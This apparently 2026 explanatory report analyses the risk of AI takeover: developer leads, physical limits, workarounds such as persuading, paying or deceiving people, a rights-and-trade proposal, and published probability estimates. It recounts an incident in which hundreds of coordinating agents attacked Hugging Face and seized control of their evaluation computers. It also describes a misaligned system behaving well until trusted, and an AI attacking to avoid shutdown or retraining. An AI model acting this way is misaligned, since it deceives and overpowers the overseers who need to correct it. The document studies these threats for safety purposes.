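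The two agreed on many of the factors that widen or narrow a lead. A lead grows if success brings more resources, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if information leaks, if competitors share standards, or if they need one another's products. Hanson observed that the present form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated every rival form, while farming and industry, whose methods were easier to copy, led to much less unequal results.

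AI development today partly fits both accounts. Progress comes from many small experimental results, as Hanson expected, and the leading companies all use the same basic architecture, so a discovery at one is often useful at another. But a single model now does many kinds of work, and the companies have become secretive. Anthropic, for instance, withheld most of METR's evidence, partly to keep competitors from learning how to go faster.

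Kokotajlo's 2019 essay includes a simple model of how a project could build a lead through secrecy, even if it is far less productive than the rest of the world combined. Suppose the leader makes 12 discoveries a month and each of nine rivals makes 10. If the rivals publish everything and the leader publishes nothing, the leader can use 102 new discoveries a month and each rival only 90. But if the rivals share their results only among themselves, each can still use 90, while the leader has only its own 12. Kokotajlo thinks such a coalition would be hard to form, because AI research depends on a few talented people who talk face to face.

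### How far apart the developers are

Nobody has a reliable measure of the gaps between developers in 2026. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) assumed that competitors would be three to nine months behind a fictional leading company. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced similar steps in automating their research in September 2026, which suggests a gap of months rather than years. METR found that progress sped up more at Anthropic than among all developers together. This might mean that Anthropic is pulling away or, if Naam is right, that it has caught up.

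Theft could quickly erase a leading laboratory's advantage. Paul Christiano helped invent the training method based on human feedback and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In an interview published as Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he warned that thieves might well obtain a very powerful system or the techniques for building it. This would keep the first laboratory from gaining a decisive advantage, but it could make an AI takeover more likely, because a laboratory that wanted to stop and fix a dangerous model would now have a competitor with the same model. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks people worry too much about rivals catching up by ordinary means, but he shares Christiano's concern about theft.

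A lead can also compound without a runaway. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, models two economic blocs. The leader uses AI more widely because its technology is better, and it learns from that use how to improve the technology. If computing hardware is plentiful, the gap keeps growing when the product of these two effects is greater than the product of the rates at which the gaps in technology and use would otherwise close. If each effect is 0.4 and each closing rate is 0.3, the products are 0.16 and 0.09, so the leader pulls further ahead. If each effect is 0.2 instead, their product is 0.04 and the follower catches up.

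Sytsma's simulations produced both outcomes across a wide range of assumptions. The follower achieved much more by acting while the gap was small, and could do little once self-improving AI was widening it. But he assumed that the AI systems work reliably and left out loss of control, so the study is about one group of people gaining an advantage over another. A misaligned system would gain that advantage only if it escaped its owners' control.

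### What intelligence needs from the world

In the 2014 reading group, Christiano doubted that a small project could outgrow everyone else. A team with a billion-dollar budget that became 1,000 times as productive would still be smaller than the world's armed forces, and at 10,000 times it would account for only a modest fraction of world output. (A company that spends 50 billion dollars a year would need only a 200-fold gain to reach that second level.) He thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than the company was to seize theirs.

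Factories take time as well as money to build. According to Sytsma, a chip plant takes 2.5 to 6.5 years and a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5 years. A laboratory with a three-month lead in software would lose it long before its first new plant opened, unless its AI could build much faster or take over existing plants. *Superintelligence 6* reports Kevin Kelly's view that faster thinking will run into slower processes such as experiments. These would delay new weapons and robots even if they did not slow the software loop.

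An AI also depends on people while they run its power stations, replace its failed chips and guard its buildings. If it attacked them before it had substitutes, it would cut off its own supplies. This dependence gives people some protection early on, but it also gives a system that can wait a reason to cooperate until it no longer needs them.

Other AI systems might also resist. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira interviews the commentator Prakash Narayanan, who argues that no single system can take control of the future because AI is "a multiplayer game" in which somebody has to pay for every data centre. Rivalry would make it harder for any single system to rule, but it would protect people only if some of the rivals were on their side. Otherwise, several AI systems could divide the world among themselves, much as the European powers divided Africa.

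Human affairs are also hard to predict. A chess program knows every move its opponent can make, but a system planning a coup would have to guess how officers, voters and foreign governments would react to an unprecedented situation. If its plan depended on ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of working, the plan would have about an 11 per cent chance of success. A capable system would adapt its plan, however. Being able to retry each failed step once, with the same odds, would raise its chance of success to about 66 per cent. It could retry only if people did not notice the first attempt or could not respond, so early detection matters a great deal.

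Bostrom took human dominance over other animals as evidence that a modest advantage in thinking can bring enormous power. *Superintelligence 8* notes that the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised this claim. Human power also rests on large numbers, hands and shared knowledge, and a human alone in a forest does not rule it. But a superintelligence could start with all the knowledge humans have recorded and run as many copies of itself as its chips allowed.

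### How an AI might get around these limits

People who answer the practical objections usually start by pointing out that an AI need not build everything itself. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagined companies converting car factories to make robots, as countries converted civilian factories to military production in wartime. Until there were enough robots, unskilled workers could follow a superintelligence's instructions on their phones. This would shorten the delay, but somebody would still have to supply the motors, metals and electricity, and car plants took many months to convert in past wars.

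An AI could also work through people by persuading, paying or deceiving them. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano expects capable systems to run manipulation campaigns, create new weapons and commandeer robots and other infrastructure. He thinks there could be billions of such systems four years from now, each better than the best humans and much faster. A human conspiracy on that scale would soon fall apart because members would misunderstand one another, lose interest or confess. Copies of one model might keep working together, although they could share a weakness that people discovered.

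The best evidence on copies acting together is the attack on Hugging Face. According to Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* (2026), around 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack and divided the tasks among themselves. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, say the agents ended up controlling the computers that ran their evaluation, and that the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover. They add that the agents did not come to see humans as obstacles or try to take over completely.

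Those two missing elements are most of the difference between a break-in and a takeover, so the incident is good evidence that many copies can coordinate but only weak evidence that they would try to rule. The agents also faced the defences of companies, not of governments expecting an attack. Thezvi lists several ways a worse incident could still end well. The AI might get its reward and lose interest in further control, it might hold back because of the risks, or people might notice in time.

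The easiest way for a self-improving system to gain power may be for people to give it authority. The competition that drives gradual disempowerment would push governments and companies to do so. A misaligned system that behaved well until people had given it enough authority would not need to overcome factories, guards or armies, because it would already be running them. In the same interview series, 80,000 Hours reports Kokotajlo's worry that about ten minds would make almost every decision, because a handful of companies would each run a few models in a million copies.

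*AI 2027* turns these ideas into a story. AI agents start out as unreliable assistants. The leading company then uses better agents to speed up its own research, and AI takes over more of that research until it produces systems that people can no longer understand or check. When evidence appears that one of these systems has the wrong goals, the story splits into two endings. In one, the company slows down and builds a system that people can control. In the other, it carries on because of competition with China, the government gives the AI wide authority, robots replace human workers, and the AI takes over by about 2030. The story followed about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people, so it is a carefully considered example, but the whole sequence is less likely than any one of its steps.

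### Whether rights and trade could prevent a conflict

Even an AI that could overpower people might do better by making deals with them. Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that people and AI systems with different goals are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked. People could attack by switching the AI off or retraining it, and the AI could attack by disabling everyone able to do that. The table gives invented payoffs, with the people's first.

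| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep the peace** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **People attack** | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the AI expects peace, its payoff is 8 for attacking and 6 for keeping the peace. If it expects an attack, its payoff is 2 for attacking and 0 for keeping the peace. People face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 2 each. Salib and Goldstein propose changing the payoffs by giving AI systems legal rights to own property, make contracts and sue for harm. The AI could then sell its work and buy computing power, and both sides would lose a valuable trading partner if they fought.

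If trade raised the value of peace from 6 to 10 for each side, neither would gain by attacking a peaceful partner, but each would still do better to attack a partner that was about to attack. With these numbers, each side does best to keep the peace if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. Rights would have to be hard to revoke, because an AI that expected people to cancel them after the next election would have little reason to rely on them.

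The proposal is weakest in the situation a runaway would produce. If the AI could take everything at little risk, attacking might be worth 50 to it whatever people did, compared with 10 from trade. The principle of comparative advantage, which economists would cite in reply, doesn't rule out an attack. It says that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, but the gain is relative to not trading, not to robbery. It also doesn't guarantee that people could live on what they earned. If a person's work were worth $5 a day to the AI, and the land and energy that kept the person alive were worth $50, the AI would gain more by using the land and energy itself.

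Property rights could also let AI systems gain wealth and influence legally, which might begin a gradual loss of human power. Salib and Goldstein's idea is most promising while humans and AI systems can still hurt each other and each needs what the other produces. That period would last longer if AI ability rose more slowly.

### What the stated probabilities rest on

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) estimates the probability that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. It divides the argument into six premises, estimates the probability of each assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies these probabilities together.

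| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that plan strategically and outperform humans at important tasks | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
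| This leads to nearly all of humanity losing power permanently | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's first five premises together give a 5.4 per cent chance of a takeover, and all six give about 5 per cent. He later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. The method shows where people disagree, but the result is very sensitive to the guesses. The first two premises look much more probable now than in 2021. If both are certain, the chance of a takeover is about 10 per cent, and if the next three are also 80 per cent each, it is 51 per cent. A long list of premises tends to produce a low number even when each seems fairly likely, and it leaves out other routes to the same outcome.

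In November 2026 Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen against the US military. If companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would expect "something like a coin flip". He told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 than 1 per cent, and that without a slowdown there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence in that time.

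His estimates have risen quickly. Stiripesurse.ro's *Viitorul nu sună prea bine* reports that in 2023 he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance, with no date, of a takeover in which many or most people die. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that in September 2026 he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent over one year and 15 per cent over three. The one-year figure had roughly doubled in two months. His main reasons were AI's recent results in mathematics and computer science, and reports from Anthropic and METR that progress had about doubled. These are evidence that progress is faster, but not that the resulting systems would try to take over. He bases that claim on the way training rewards high scores and on incidents such as the Hugging Face attack.

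Other researchers assess the chances of different events. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, estimated in December 2024 that AI had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of causing human extinction within thirty years. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* cites Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade at more than 10 per cent. In Persuasion's *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares says that if anyone builds a superintelligence, the most likely result is that everyone dies. His claim is conditional on someone building one, so a person could accept it and still think extinction unlikely this century.

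The AI researcher Gary Marcus, a sceptic, sees serious dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation but no credible scenario for extinction in the near future. Narayanan puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero", and Shapira also lists a debate with the economist Noah Smith under the figure 0.1 per cent. Zero is hard to defend, especially since Narayanan expects recursive self-improvement within a year and thinks all biological creatures might die. But a low figure is reasonable for someone who thinks several of the practical limits would hold. Sienicki and Sienicki add that extinction would be harder to cause than severe disruption, because people are widely scattered and some might adapt.

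People disagree about the risk of takeover partly because they disagree about how likely a runaway is. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that the software loop takes off within about three years, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 per cent. If both thought a runaway had an even chance of ending in a takeover, Erdil would put the chance of takeover through a runaway at 5 to 10 per cent and Kokotajlo at more than 25 per cent. They also disagree about how well much stronger AI systems would treat people.

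After METR's report, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Such wording adds to the confusion. Thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who complained that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence.

Christiano himself says that any figure is "an expression of someone's subjective opinion", since there is no quantitative model to consult and no set of similar events to count. Nor would a year without a takeover do much to show which estimate was right. If someone in November 2026 thought 10 per cent and 1 per cent were equally plausible estimates of the risk over the next year, a year without a takeover would lower the probability that the higher estimate was right only from 50 to 48 per cent.
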